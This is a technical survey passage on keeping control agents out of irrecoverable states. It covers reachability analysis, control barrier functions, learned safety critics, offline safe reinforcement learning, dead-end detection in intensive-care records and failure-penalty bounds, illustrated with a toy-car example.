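The method can also allow for wind, slippery ground or another vehicle. The transition rule then has a third input w, the disturbance, which can take any value within limits set by the designer. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, treat the problem as a game between the agent and the disturbance. With k counting the steps still to go, their equation is

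Vₖ₊₁(s) = min{ l(s), max min Vₖ(T(s, a, w)) },

where the maximum is over actions a and the minimum is over disturbances w. The minimum is inside the maximum, so the agent chooses an action first and the disturbance then does the most harm it can.

Suppose the toy car's wheels can slip, so that a moving car may travel one unit further than its speed at any step. When braking from speed 5, the car is still moving for four steps, so slipping can add four units to the stopping distance, and the required gap rises from 11 to 15. If a parked car could also slide one unit at every step, no gap would be enough and the safe set would be empty.

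In this version, a negative value means that failure occurs in the worst case, not that it is certain. At d = 13, v = 5, the car crashes in the worst case, but it stops in time if it brakes fully and slips no more than twice. The set of all states with a negative value is called the backward reachable tube. It includes the violation set and every state from which the disturbance could force a violation.

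Feng and colleagues also use the disturbance to represent errors in the model, such as omitted friction. The computed boundary then depends less on exact knowledge of T, but the protection covers only errors within the limits the designer chose for the disturbance, and wider limits shrink the safe set.

### The cost of a grid

Position and speed are usually continuous, so a program cannot store V for every state. The standard method is to store it at the points of a grid and estimate the values in between. With M points along each axis and n state variables, the grid has Mⁿ points. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) works this out for 101 points per axis: 10,201 points for two variables, more than 10⁸ for four and more than 10¹² for six. Storing one number at each point of the six-variable grid would take several terabytes. A robot arm usually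 needs a position and a speed for every joint, so a seven-joint arm needs at least 14 variables and a grid of about 10²⁸ points.

Faster hardware helps only to a limited extent. In *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) wrote a solver for a single workstation graphics card and timed it on problems in which one vehicle evades another.

| State variables | Points per axis | Total points | Time for one solution |
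|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 133,000 | 8.9 ms |
| 3 | 101 | 1.03 million | 102 ms |
| 4 | 31 | 0.92 million | 16.4 ms |
| 4 | 51 | 6.8 million | 222 ms |

The time rises faster than the number of points, partly because a finer grid also needs shorter time steps. These speeds are still impressive, since engineers have usually computed such boundaries in advance and stored them. But Weekly and Bayen say the exponential growth remains, and they recommend other methods above four dimensions. With six variables and 51 points per axis, the grid would have 17.6 billion points and take up 70 GB in their number format, while their card has 20 GB of memory.

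*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) puts the usual limit for grids at five or six variables, with computing times of seconds to minutes. This looks optimistic for six variables. In *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026), computing the value function for a six-variable vehicle took more than 115 hours, even on a coarse grid. The result took up 2.4 GB, or about 26 points per axis if each value takes eight bytes and the axes are equally fine. The controller that used it crashed before completing three laps because the estimates between grid points were too inaccurate.

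Even in four dimensions, the computed boundary depends on numerical choices. Weekly and Bayen compared their solver with a widely used one on the same four-variable problem. With the default settings, their backward reachable tube was 7.1–7.5% smaller, so their solver classed some states as safe that the other classed as unsafe. Most of the difference came from how each program treated the edges of the grid and how much it smoothed the solution. After the researchers matched these settings, the two tubes agreed to within 0.6%. The mathematical guarantee applies to the exact solution, so a designer should treat states close to a computed boundary as uncertain.

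A computed V is also valid only for the violation set and dynamics used to compute it. If a robot discovers a new obstacle, the program has to compute V again. Weekly and Bayen therefore wanted a solver fast enough for a robot to recompute its boundary as it moves. Learned approximations of V can handle many more variables, but their errors are harder to bound.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function describes a region, often smaller than the safe set, that contains no violations and in which the agent can always choose to stay. Tan and colleagues define it in discrete time as a function h of the state that meets two conditions, for some fixed α greater than 0 and at most 1:

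1. h(s) < 0 for every s in the violation set.
2. For every s with h(s) ≥ 0, the largest value of h(T(s, a)) over all actions a is at least (1 − α)h(s).

The certified set consists of all states with h ≥ 0. The first condition ensures that it contains no violations. The second ensures that from any state s in the set, some action leads to a state where h is at least (1 − α)h(s) ≥ 0, which is also in the set. (This assumes that a best action exists, as it does when there are finitely many actions.) The same is true at each later state, so the agent can stay in the set forever. Checking one step from every state in the set therefore replaces searching through infinite sequences of actions.

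The parameter α controls how quickly the agent may approach the boundary. For the toy car, we can use h = d − 1 − v(v − 1)/2, which is 10 when d = 21 and v = 5. Braking would keep h at 10, holding speed would reduce it to 5, and accelerating would reduce it to −1. With α = 1, h only has to stay at or above 0, so the car may brake or hold its speed. With α = 0.1, h must stay at or above 9, so the car must brake.

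This h is the value function V from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. In discrete time, V meets both conditions if a best action exists, because V is never larger than the margin l and the best action never lowers V. V is then the control barrier function with the largest possible certified set. In continuous time, the second condition limits how fast h may fall, and the usual definition requires h to be smooth. V often has kinks, so it may not meet that definition.

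The definition is useful because many simpler functions also satisfy it. If the toy car has a top speed of 10, for example, h = d − 1 − 9v is a valid control barrier function. Braking reduces the gap d by v − 1, which is at most 9, and reduces 9v by 9, so h never decreases. A designer can check this in one line of algebra, without a grid.

The one-step argument can fail even if every state in the region is recoverable. For speeds up to 10, the function h = d − 1 − 4.5v is non-negative only at states in the safe set. Braking from d = 46, v = 10, where h = 0, leads to d = 37, v = 9, where h = −4.5. The car can still stop in time from there, but it has left the region where h ≥ 0, so the one-step argument no longer applies.

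Finding a control barrier function is often much harder than using one. Wang and colleagues say that no universal construction exists. For systems with polynomial equations, a program can search for a polynomial h by requiring certain expressions to be sums of squares, which are never negative. This covers every state in a continuous region without sampling, but the computation required can grow quickly with the number of variables and the degree of the polynomial.

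*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), which applies control barrier functions to an F-16 jet, attributes much of the difficulty to limits on the agent's actions. If the toy car had unlimited brakes, it could stop within one step from any speed, and h = d − 1 would be enough. Because its brakes are limited, the designer has to work out how far ahead the car must start slowing down.

### Starting from a backup policy

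A designer who cannot find a formula for h may still know one safe situation and a simple way to reach it. This approach needs a backup policy and a small region S₀, outside the violation set, that the system never leaves while following that policy. For the toy car, these can again be full braking and the set of states in which the car is parked with d ≥ 1.

*Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) describes a common way to find S₀ for more complicated machines. The engineer picks a resting point, such as hovering in place for a drone, and designs a simple controller that pulls the system back to it. Near that point, the engineer can often find a function, similar to energy, that never increases while the controller is running. If the function's value is low enough at the start, it stays low, and the system stays near the resting point.

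Now let S be the set of states from which the backup policy avoids violation for T steps and ends in S₀. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) states the theorem that an agent in S can always stay there. In discrete time, suppose the agent takes one step of the backup policy from a state in S. If it continues with that policy, it will be in S₀ after T − 1 more steps. It will still be there one step later, because it never leaves S₀ under the backup policy. The new state is therefore also in S.

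A program can test whether a state is in S by simulating a single trajectory from it. This needs no grid, so it works for systems with many more variables. If T = 0, S is just S₀, and a larger T makes S bigger. With T = 5, the toy car's certified set includes all gaps of 11 or more at speed 5. It includes no states at speed 6, however large the gap, because a car at that speed takes six steps to stop.

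Stopping the simulation early therefore rejects states from which the agent could recover, whereas stopping the backward recursion early accepts states from which it cannot.

A larger T cannot make up for a poor backup policy. Suppose the toy car can steer into a free lane beside it in one step without changing speed. At speed 5, it can avoid the obstacle from a gap of 6. A backup policy that only brakes still needs a gap of 11, so states with gaps from 6 to 10 stay outside the certified set for every T. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) identifies this dependence on the backup controller as a limitation of the standard method and proposes a more general version.

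Some recoverable states have no path to S₀. For example, if S₀ contains only states where the aircraft is on the ground, a solar-powered aircraft that can circle forever but has nowhere to land is outside the certified set under any backup policy.

### Recoverable states treated as lost

Both shortcuts produce an inner approximation, a set that lies within the safe set but may omit part of it. An agent that must stay in the certified set has to treat every state outside it as irrecoverable. With h = d − 1 − 9v, the toy car needs a gap of at least 46 at speed 5, so it has to avoid gaps from 11 to 45 at that speed, even though it could stop in time from any of them.

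This can make a task impossible. The car must reach a speed of at least 1 to move forward, and the certified set requires a gap of at least 10 at that speed. A car that starts further away can therefore never get closer than 10 units to the obstacle, although the true safe set would let it creep up to a gap of 1. If its task is to stop within 5 units of a loading dock, it will always fail.

A designer can regain some of the lost states by combining certificates. If the agent can stay inside each of two regions, it can also stay inside their union by following whichever certificate covers its current state. But it may be unable to stay inside their overlap. From many states, for example, the motorway car could obey either of its two rules forever, but not both. A designer who certifies each hazard separately may therefore approve states from which the agent is certain to fail.

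It is also hard to tell how much of the safe set an inner approximation leaves out. With three state variables, a designer can compute the full safe set on a grid and compare the two. Wang and Zhang do this for a learned set, using a 91 × 91 × 40 grid for a car steering around an obstacle. A grid is not feasible for a robot arm with 14 variables, so a designer who finds that the certified set is small may be unable to tell whether the full safe set is also small or the certificate leaves much of it out.

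## Learning the boundary from data

An engineer who lacks the transition rule T, or whose system has too many variables for a grid, can try to learn the boundary from recorded transitions instead. Each record gives a state s, an action a, the next state s′ and whether a violation occurred. The usual tool is a safety critic, a learned function that estimates the risk of a future violation after taking a given action in a given state. It is normally a neural network, which can handle many variables but can be badly wrong in states unlike those in its training data.

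### Whose risk the critic measures

The risk of a future violation depends on how the agent will behave later. One kind of critic assumes that the agent will follow its current policy π, and another assumes that it will take the best available action at every step. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, give an equation for each in deterministic systems. Let i(s) be 1 if s is in the violation set and 0 otherwise, and let b(s, a) be 1 if a violation will follow and 0 if none ever will. If π always picks the same action in a given state, the two update rules are:

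| | Critic of the current policy | Critic of the best actions |
|---|---|---|
| Update | b(s, a) ← i(s) + (1 − i(s)) b(s′, π(s′)) | b(s, a) ← i(s) + (1 − i(s)) min b(s′, a′) |
| Meaning of b(s, a) = 0 | π avoids violation forever after a | Some policy avoids violation forever after a |

The minimum is over the next action a′. Under both rules, an action is unsafe if the agent is already in violation or if the next state is unsafe. The rules differ only in their assumption about the next action.

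Suppose the toy car's policy is to hold its speed until the gap is 6 or less and then brake fully. At speed 5 this is always too late, so the first critic gives a risk of 1 even at a gap of 1,000. At the same speed, the second critic correctly puts the boundary between gaps of 10 and 11. If the policy learns to start braking at a gap of 15, it can stop from every gap of 11 or more at speed 5, and the two critics then agree for that speed.

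No policy can recover from an irrecoverable state, so an exact critic of the current policy never accepts one. Its only error is to label a state irrecoverable when a better policy could save it. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the safe set as the union of the regions that individual policies can keep safe. A critic of one policy, such as the critic in Recovery RL, can find only the region that policy can keep safe.

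### Too many solutions

Like the exact reachability equation, the best-action rule has solutions other than the true boundary. One is a critic that classifies every action as unsafe, which is consistent with any data.

Castellano and colleagues prove that this is the only solution with no safe states. Every other solution describes a region where the agent can stay forever without a violation and which it can't enter from outside. The region is safe, but it may be smaller than it needs to be. Suppose a critic treats the toy car's obstacle as 9 units closer than it is, so that the car needs a gap of 20 at speed 5. The car has no reverse gear, so once it is too close to meet this stricter limit, it can never meet it again, and the rule holds in every state. The same is true for any other number of units, so the toy car has infinitely many solutions.

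To avoid the useless solution, Castellano and colleagues give the critic some state-action pairs that they already know are safe. They use the current critic to label the recorded transitions, retrain it on the known safe pairs and the transitions labelled unsafe, and repeat until its predictions match its labels. They tested this on a simulated pendulum that must not fall past the horizontal. Over five runs, their critic had fewer failures during training than one that uses discounting, and the safe region it learned lay inside the true safe set. However, the pendulum has only two state variables, and the known safe pairs rule out only solutions that contradict them.

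### Discounting the margin

The more common remedy changes the equation so that it has only one solution. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, added a discount factor γ to the equation from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. With a margin l(s) that is negative in the violation set, the discounted safety Bellman equation is

V(s) = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ min{ l(s), max V(T(s, a)) },

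where the maximum runs over the actions a. Setting γ = 1 gives back the exact equation.

When γ < 1, repeatedly applying the right-hand side brings every starting guess for V closer to the same solution. If two guesses differ by at most D in any state, they differ by at most γD after one sweep through the states. The first term is the same for both guesses, taking a maximum and a minimum can't widen the difference, and multiplying by γ shrinks it. With γ = 0.99, any initial difference falls below 1% of its size after 459 sweeps.

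The agent doesn't need T for this. For each recorded transition, it can calculate the right-hand side from l(s) and its current estimate at s′, and move its estimate for s a small step towards the result. It stores a value for each state and action, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, so that it can take the maximum over actions it has never seen from that exact state.

Discounting also moves the boundary, and in a deterministic system it can only enlarge the estimated safe set. The exact value of a state is never larger than its current margin, and the discounted equation mixes in some of that margin, so discounting can raise the value but never lower it. Every state in the true safe set still has a value of at least 0, but some irrecoverable states may now have one too, which produces false safe errors.

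The toy car at d = 10, v = 5, with l = d − 1, has an exact value of −1. The discounted value depends on γ:

| γ | Value at d = 10, v = 5 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.86 | false safe |
| 0.95 | −0.04 | irrecoverable, narrowly |
| 0.99 | −0.80 | irrecoverable |
| 1 | −1 | irrecoverable |

With γ = 0.9, the margin at the start outweighs a crash four steps later. Faster cars need a γ much closer to 1. At speed 30 the car needs a gap of 436, so 435 is too short, but even γ = 0.99 gives it a value of about +41. Raising the threshold above 0 does not fix this, because a car parked at d = 1 is safe and has a value of exactly 0. Getting the sign right at d = 435 requires a γ of about 0.9998, which raises the number of sweeps from 459 to about 23,000.

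*λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets γ as the probability that an episode continues, so that with probability 1 − γ it ends at once and only the current margin counts. This interpretation is approximately right. If episodes ended at random, the value would be the average of the smallest margin reached before the end. The equation instead takes the smaller of the current margin and an average, which gives an equal or higher value.

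*Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the discount ad hoc, perhaps because no objective for a whole trajectory leads to it. The paper contrasts it with a method by Akametalu and colleagues that starts from such an objective. But that method can make the safe set too large or too small when γ is below 1, because later violations count for less.

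*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) claims to combine a single solution with the exact boundary, and reports close agreement with Hamilton–Jacobi solutions in numerical tests. Wang and Zhang see a practical weakness in this type of approach. The sign of the value is correct in theory, but discounting shrinks the value towards zero when the danger is far in the future, so a small error in the network can flip the sign.

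### A gap between safe and irrecoverable values

Tan and colleagues use ordinary discounted rewards and no margin at all. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each step that does not end in a violation and 0 for a step that does, and the episode ends at the first violation. From a state in the safe set, the best policy collects a reward of 1 forever, so the value is

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

From an irrecoverable state, the rewards stop when the violation occurs. If H is an upper bound on the time to failure, the agent can collect at most H rewards, so the value is at most

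1 + γ + … + γ^(H−1) = (1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, the toy car's state at d = 11, v = 5 has a value of 100. At d = 10, v = 5, the value is 2.97 because the car takes three steps without a violation before it crashes. A parked car 1,000 units away also has a value of 100. Unlike the discounted margin, this reward doesn't give a recoverable state a higher value for being farther from danger, so a single threshold can separate recoverable states from irrecoverable ones.

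The gap between the sets is at least 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ) = γ^H/(1 − γ). With a threshold in the middle, a learned value function puts every state on the correct side if its error is always less than half the gap, γ^H/(2(1 − γ)). Tan and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the learned function minus the threshold is a valid control barrier function. For γ = 0.99 and safe states worth 100:

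| Bound on time to failure, H | Highest possible value of an irrecoverable state | Tolerated error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 45.2 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 18.3 |
| 500 | 99.3 | 0.33 |

The paper describes the bound as very permissive, which is true for H = 10. (Its worked example for that case gives a tolerated error of about 47, which does not match the theorem.) At H = 500, however, the network must be accurate to within about a third of a percent of its full range. Raising γ to 0.999 increases the tolerated error to 303 out of a range of 1,000, but again slows learning.

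The theorem requires this accuracy in every state, whereas training only reduces the average error over states in the data. This difference mattered when Tan and colleagues trained a network to balance a pole on a moving cart. The network's own best policy kept the pole up for an average of 493 out of 500 steps, but when they used the same network to screen random actions, the pole fell after about nine. This happened partly because an episode ends at the first violation, so the agent never reaches most of the violation set and the network can assign those states any value.

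They improved the boundary by limiting the network's output to the possible range and training it directly on violating states, whose value they knew to be 0. Even their best version did not prevent every violation. They set the threshold at 50, halfway up the range. With a perfect value function, the theorem then covers failures that take up to 68 steps, so a designer who uses this threshold assumes that failures take no longer.

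Tan and colleagues also tested how the choice of data affects critics, training them on recordings of random, expert and mixed behaviour for three simulated walking robots. The critics trained only on random behaviour kept two of the three robots safe longest. Expert recordings contain few mistakes from which to learn the boundary. But the test also used random actions, which favours critics trained on them.

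### When the agent cannot try anything new

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of records. The best-action rule takes a minimum over every possible next action, including those that nobody tried. If the network underestimates the risk of one untried action, the minimum will select it, and an irrecoverable state will look safe. The agent can't correct the error because it can't collect new experience.

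Zheng and colleagues designed FISOR to avoid this. It uses the discounted safety equation with the signs reversed, so a positive value means a future violation. It fits the value of a state to the values of the recorded actions, instead of taking the minimum over all actions, and penalizes estimates that are too high more than those that are too low. If the parameter τ is 0.9, for example, the penalty for being above a recorded action's value is nine times the penalty for being below it by the same amount. This pulls the estimate down towards the value of the best recorded action without evaluating untried ones.

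The estimate is still above the true minimum. Suppose that in some state 10% of the recorded actions lead to safety, with a value of −1, and the other 90% lead to a violation, with a value of 3. With τ = 0.9, the fitted value is 1, so FISOR would classify the state as irrecoverable even though some recorded actions lead to safety. A τ closer to 1 reduces this error but makes the estimate depend on fewer records.

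Zheng and colleagues prefer a margin to a sum of future costs because, with a sum, a state counts as safe only if its sum is exactly zero, which a network with small errors will rarely output. With a margin, safe states can have values well below zero. Once FISOR has learned the boundary, it trains a policy to seek reward inside the safe region and to keep violations as small as possible outside it.

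### Learning the safe set layer by layer

*Monotone Viability Learning*, by Wang and Zhang, adapts the round-by-round deletion of states to cases where T is unknown. The method trains a new yes/no classifier for each round, or layer, using only recorded transitions.

At layer k, a transition gets the label "yes" if it involved no violation and its next state belongs to the set from layer k − 1. For each state, the classifier estimates how often the recorded behaviour leads to a "yes". The method keeps the state if this estimate is at least a fixed minimum, which Wang and Zhang set at 10%. The minimum is low because a state needs only one safe action to qualify, and the people or programs that produced the data may usually have chosen a different one.

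The labels are still 0 or 1 at layer 50, so the values don't shrink as the horizon grows, and the method avoids the numerical problem that Wang and Zhang see in discounted values. But the sets can only shrink, so the method never restores a state that the classifier wrongly deletes.

The toy car shows how such an error spreads. Suppose one layer wrongly deletes the state d = 1, v = 0, in which the car is parked next to the obstacle. The only safe action from d = 1, v = 1 is to brake into that parked state, so the next layer deletes d = 1, v = 1 as well. Later layers delete d = 2, v = 2, then d = 4, v = 3, then d = 7, v = 4 and, five layers after the original mistake, d = 11, v = 5, even though their classifiers make no new errors. A later layer can still delete a state that a classifier wrongly keeps.

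Wang and Zhang therefore protect some states from deletion. If a recorded trajectory continues from a state for at least k steps without a violation, the method keeps that state through layer k regardless of the classifier's output. In a deterministic system, this can't cause a false safe error at that layer, because the recorded trajectory shows that the agent can last k steps. When they removed this protection in an experiment on eight tasks, average costs rose and rewards fell.

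### What the data must contain

Wang and Zhang prove that the method works if the data cover the safe set well enough. The theorem assumes deterministic transitions and the same conditions on states and actions as their earlier convergence result. Let C be a set of non-violating states in which the recorded behaviour always has a probability of at least α of choosing an action that stays in C. Suppose that the classifiers never underestimate the probability of a "yes" by more than ε₋ or overestimate it by more than ε₊. If the minimum p for keeping a state satisfies

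ε₊ < p ≤ α − ε₋,

then the final learned set contains all of C and no irrecoverable states. If C is the whole safe set, the method recovers it exactly.

With p = 10%, this means the recorded behaviour must choose a suitable action more than 10% of the time in every state of C, unless the classifier never underestimates. Data from a toy car that brakes, holds or accelerates at random would meet this condition, because every safe state has at least one safe action and the car chooses it at least a third of the time. If the data came from a driver who never brakes hard, the condition would fail, and the method could wrongly exclude every state from which only hard braking avoids failure.

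Continuous actions make the condition harder to meet. Near the boundary, the sharpest possible turn may be the only one that avoids a collision, and an agent that picks its steering angle uniformly at random will almost never choose it. Wang and Zhang's test data for a steering car avoid this problem by including actions at the steering limits as well as random ones. Records of ordinary driving are unlikely to contain many turns at those limits.

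The conditions on classifier error also implicitly require enough data, since a network can only be accurate about a state if it was trained on enough similar ones. The theorem does not give the number of records needed. A designer cannot check the error bounds from the records alone, because the true probabilities are unknown.

### Results on a steering car and 17 tasks

Wang and Zhang compared learned sets with the grid solution for their steering car, which moves at constant speed. They trained their method and FISOR on the same 200,000 transitions. A third method, FVI, used the true dynamics. The table gives averages over three runs. "Overlap" is the area shared by the learned set and the grid solution, as a percentage of the area covered by either.

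| | Monotone Viability Learning | FISOR | FVI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the computed safe set | 99.34% | 94.48% | 99.07% |
| False safe, as a share of states outside the safe set | 0.42% | 0.00% | 0.21% |
| False irrecoverable, as a share of the safe set | 0.62% | 5.52% | 0.91% |
| Training time | 46 s | 84 s | 2,985 s |

Monotone Viability Learning has the best overlap, but also the most false safe errors. An engineer who cannot tolerate any collisions might prefer FISOR, even though it rejects about one safe state in eighteen. FISOR differs only slightly from FVI in both kinds of error, and three runs are too few to draw firm conclusions from those differences.

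FISOR may have accepted too few states because its one-sided fit overestimates the risk when most recorded actions are bad. Errors in the network could also contribute. Wang and Zhang instead attribute FISOR's caution to its use of zero as the threshold for a discounted value. That is less likely and cannot be the whole explanation, because this car is deterministic, so exact discounting could only make FISOR accept too many states.

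They then tested complete policies on 17 tasks from a standard offline benchmark, eight with simulated robots and nine with simulated driving. Each policy imitates recorded trajectories that had high rewards and low costs. Before the agent takes an action, a second classifier checks whether that action is likely to lead into the learned safe set. If not, the agent picks a replacement with a low predicted cost.

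With the benchmark's cost limit scaled to 1, Monotone Viability Learning had an average cost of 0.04 on the robot tasks and 0.03 on the driving tasks, and stayed below the limit on all 17 tasks. FISOR's average costs were 0.17 and 0.38, and its average rewards were lower on both groups. It exceeded the limit on one driving task, with a cost of 1.26, although Zheng and colleagues had reported that it met the limit on every task they tried. A third method, GSCO, also stayed below the limit on all 17 tasks, but had lower average rewards than Monotone Viability Learning.

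These results are less informative about the learned boundary than the steering-car test. The limit is 10 units of cost per episode, so an average of 0.04 of that limit is about 0.4 units per episode, and the agent still commits some violations. Much of the low cost is also due to the imitation policy, whose average cost on the robot tasks was already just within the limit without any safety check. Nobody computed the true safe sets for these tasks, so a low cost could come from an accurate boundary or from an agent that seldom goes near it.

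### Dead-ends in intensive care

Researchers have also looked for irrecoverable states in hospital records, where there is no simulator or grid to check the results against. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) defines a medical dead-end as a condition from which a patient will die regardless of later treatment. The aim is to warn doctors about treatments that lead towards such states, because the data are too limited to find the best treatment.

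"Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments" trains two networks without discounting. The first learns from a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else, so the optimal value of a treatment is minus the lowest probability of death achievable after it. A patient is therefore in a dead-end exactly when every treatment has a value of −1. The second network learns from a reward of +1 for recovery and is used to check the first. The paper also derives a rule for limiting the use of risky treatments. For example, if a treatment has at least an 80% chance of leading to death or a dead-end, a policy should choose it no more than 20% of the time.

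The records cover 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, of whom 1,881 died. Each patient's record is divided into four-hour steps with 44 measurements. The 25 possible treatments combine five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers kept the records of 20% of the patients for testing.

In practice, a patient receives a red flag when the median value over the 25 treatments falls below −0.25 on the first network, rather than when a treatment has a value of −1. The matching threshold on the second network is 0.75. The test uses the median because the highest value may be an error about a treatment with few records. These choices are sensible for a warning system, but they change what a red flag means. A patient can receive one even if the networks rate 12 of the 25 treatments as low-risk,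 and the −0.25 threshold corresponds to an estimated 25% chance of death, which is very different from certain death.

By this standard, more than 12% of the treatments given 24 hours before death were harmful, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. The researchers also report that 2.7% of the patients who died had entered a dead-end up to 48 hours before death, with a false positive rate of 0.2%. If the dead-end percentages apply to the whole test group, they amount to about eight patients who died and five who survived and so cannot have been in a dead-end.

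*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) extends the method. Its networks estimate the distribution of possible outcomes for each treatment, and the method scores the treatment by the average of its worst outcomes. A penalty also lowers the value of treatments with little support in the data. Killian and Ghassemi also worked on the first study, so this one is not an independent check.

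On 6,188 patients from a newer database, the method raised warnings about 10 hours earlier on average. Its probability of rating a random patient who died as being at higher risk than a random survivor was 0.79, compared with 0.66 for the original method and 0.5 for chance. Adding only the penalty to the original method raised this probability to 0.77, so most of the improvement did not depend on modelling the range of outcomes.

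This score measures how well the method predicts death. A flag counts as correct if the patient dies, even if a different treatment would have saved them. A method that flagged badly treated patients could therefore score as well as one that flagged patients whom no treatment could save.

### Why the records cannot settle it

If the records capture everything relevant about a patient's condition, one survivor is enough to show that a state is not a dead-end. Deaths alone cannot establish that a state is a dead-end, however many there are, because the patients who died received only some of the possible treatments. The records contain no evidence about whether a combination of treatments would have worked in a condition where no doctor tried it.

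The records can be misleading even for treatments that doctors did use, because doctors choose treatments for reasons the data may not include. Suppose 100 mild and 100 severe cases look identical in the records. A drug reduces the risk of death from 10% to 5% in mild cases and from 80% to 60% in severe ones. Doctors can tell which cases are severe, and they give the drug to 10 of the mild cases and 90 of the severe ones. About 55% of the treated patients die, compared with 17% of the untreated. A network trained on these records would predict a higher risk of death with the drug, even though the drug lowers the risk in both groups.

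*Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* applies the same kind of penalty as Killian and colleagues to a different treatment decision. It acknowledges the same limit, noting that the penalty reduces overestimates for rarely used treatments but cannot remove bias in who receives which treatment.

Decisions to stop treatment can also make the records misleading. Fatemi and colleagues count the last record of a patient who died as the point of death, even when doctors disconnected life support or the patient asked to stop treatment. If doctors stop treating every patient with a certain condition because they believe it is hopeless, all of those patients will die, and the condition will look like a dead-end in the records even if continued treatment would have saved some of them.

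More records of the same kind may not help much if doctors rarely depart from their usual practice. *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium* used past records to evaluate a new policy for dosing a sedative. The policy differed so much from what doctors had done that the 2,531 patients in the study's main group provided only as much information as 3 would have. A claim that a state is a dead-end is even harder to support because it concerns every possible policy.

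The researchers do not claim to have overcome these problems. Fatemi and colleagues warn that a red flag is not a mathematical dead-end and that nobody should use a red flag to deny a patient treatment. Killian and colleagues make no causal claims about treatments. A randomized trial would remove the bias in who receives which treatment, but it could still show only that the treatments it included had failed.

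## Choosing a failure penalty that keeps the agent out of irrecoverable states

A failure penalty, a negative reward for entering the violation set, can also keep an agent out of irrecoverable states without first learning their boundary. If the penalty is large enough, every action that makes a violation inevitable has a lower value than every safe action, so an agent that maximises reward stays in the safe set. Many designers add such a penalty, but they usually choose its size by trial and error. For deterministic systems, Thomas and colleagues and Massiani and colleagues each prove that a penalty of some finite size is enough.

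### How large the penalty must be

In the analysis by Thomas and colleagues, an agent that enters the violation set stays there and receives a reward of −C at every step from then on. All other rewards lie between r_min and r_max. Suppose the agent takes an unsafe action, after which a violation must follow within H steps. At best it collects r_max for H steps and then −C forever, so its return is at most

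[r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H] / (1 − γ).

After a safe action, the agent can avoid violation forever. At worst it earns r_min at every step, so its best return is at least r_min/(1 − γ). The penalty is large enough if the first number is smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and solving for C gives

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

The table shows the result for rewards between 0 and 1. Many algorithms end the episode at failure, so the last column converts C into a single penalty applied at that moment, C/(1 − γ).

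| γ | H | C must exceed | Equivalent single penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.106 | 10.6 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 0.99 | 500 | 151 | 15,100 |
| 0.9 | 100 | about 37,600 | about 376,000 |

Even a C as small as 0.106 can deter an agent that can earn 1 per step, because the penalty recurs at every step forever. Ten rewards of 1 are worth about 9.6 after discounting, and an endless penalty of 0.106 per step that starts at step ten cancels them out. In the last row, discounting shrinks a penalty 100 steps away to less than 0.003% of its size, so the penalty has to be enormous to have any effect.

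For a toy car with a top speed of 30, H is 30: one step for the unsafe action and up to 29 more before the crash. With rewards between 0 and 1, C must exceed 0.35 if γ is 0.99 and 22.6 if γ is 0.9. (Thomas and colleagues count H from the irrecoverable state and leave out the first step, so the exponent in their formula should strictly be H + 1. This hardly matters when γ is close to 1.)

Only the differences between rewards matter. If the designer adds 1 to the reward of every step without a violation, r_min and r_max both rise by 1 and the required C falls by 1. The "alive bonus" in many simulated robot tasks therefore has the same effect as a failure penalty.

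### Planning with an imperfect model

An agent that does not know the transition rule can't compute these values exactly. Thomas and colleagues therefore extend the result to a calibrated model, which predicts a set of next states that always contains the true one. The agent assumes the worst state in that set:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ min max Q(s′, a′),

where the minimum runs over the predicted next states s′, the maximum runs over the next action a′, and r includes the penalty. This equation has a single solution. It never overestimates the true value of an action, because the true next state is one of those the minimum covers.

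If C is above the bound, every unsafe action has a true value below r_min/(1 − γ), so its pessimistic value is also below r_min/(1 − γ). So if any action in a state has a pessimistic value of at least r_min/(1 − γ), the action with the highest pessimistic value is safe. With an exact model, every safe action meets this threshold.

If the model is vague, there may be no action that passes the test. Suppose the toy car is at d = 11, v = 5, and its model allows for the car travelling one unit further than it should. The predicted outcomes of braking then include d = 6, v = 4, which is irrecoverable, so even the one safe action fails the test and the theorem gives no guarantee. Thomas and colleagues expect this to happen in states far from the agent's data, where a calibrated model has to predict a large set of outcomes.

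### The algorithm and its test on four robots

Thomas and colleagues presented an algorithm based on this analysis, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), at the NeurIPS conference in 2021. The agent first collects data with random actions and then repeats the following steps:

1. It runs one episode with its current policy and stores the transitions.
2. It retrains several neural networks, each of which predicts the next state and the uncertainty in that prediction.
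3. It recalculates C from the smallest and largest rewards so far.
4. It starts from stored states and simulates H steps with its current policy, choosing one of the networks at random for each step.
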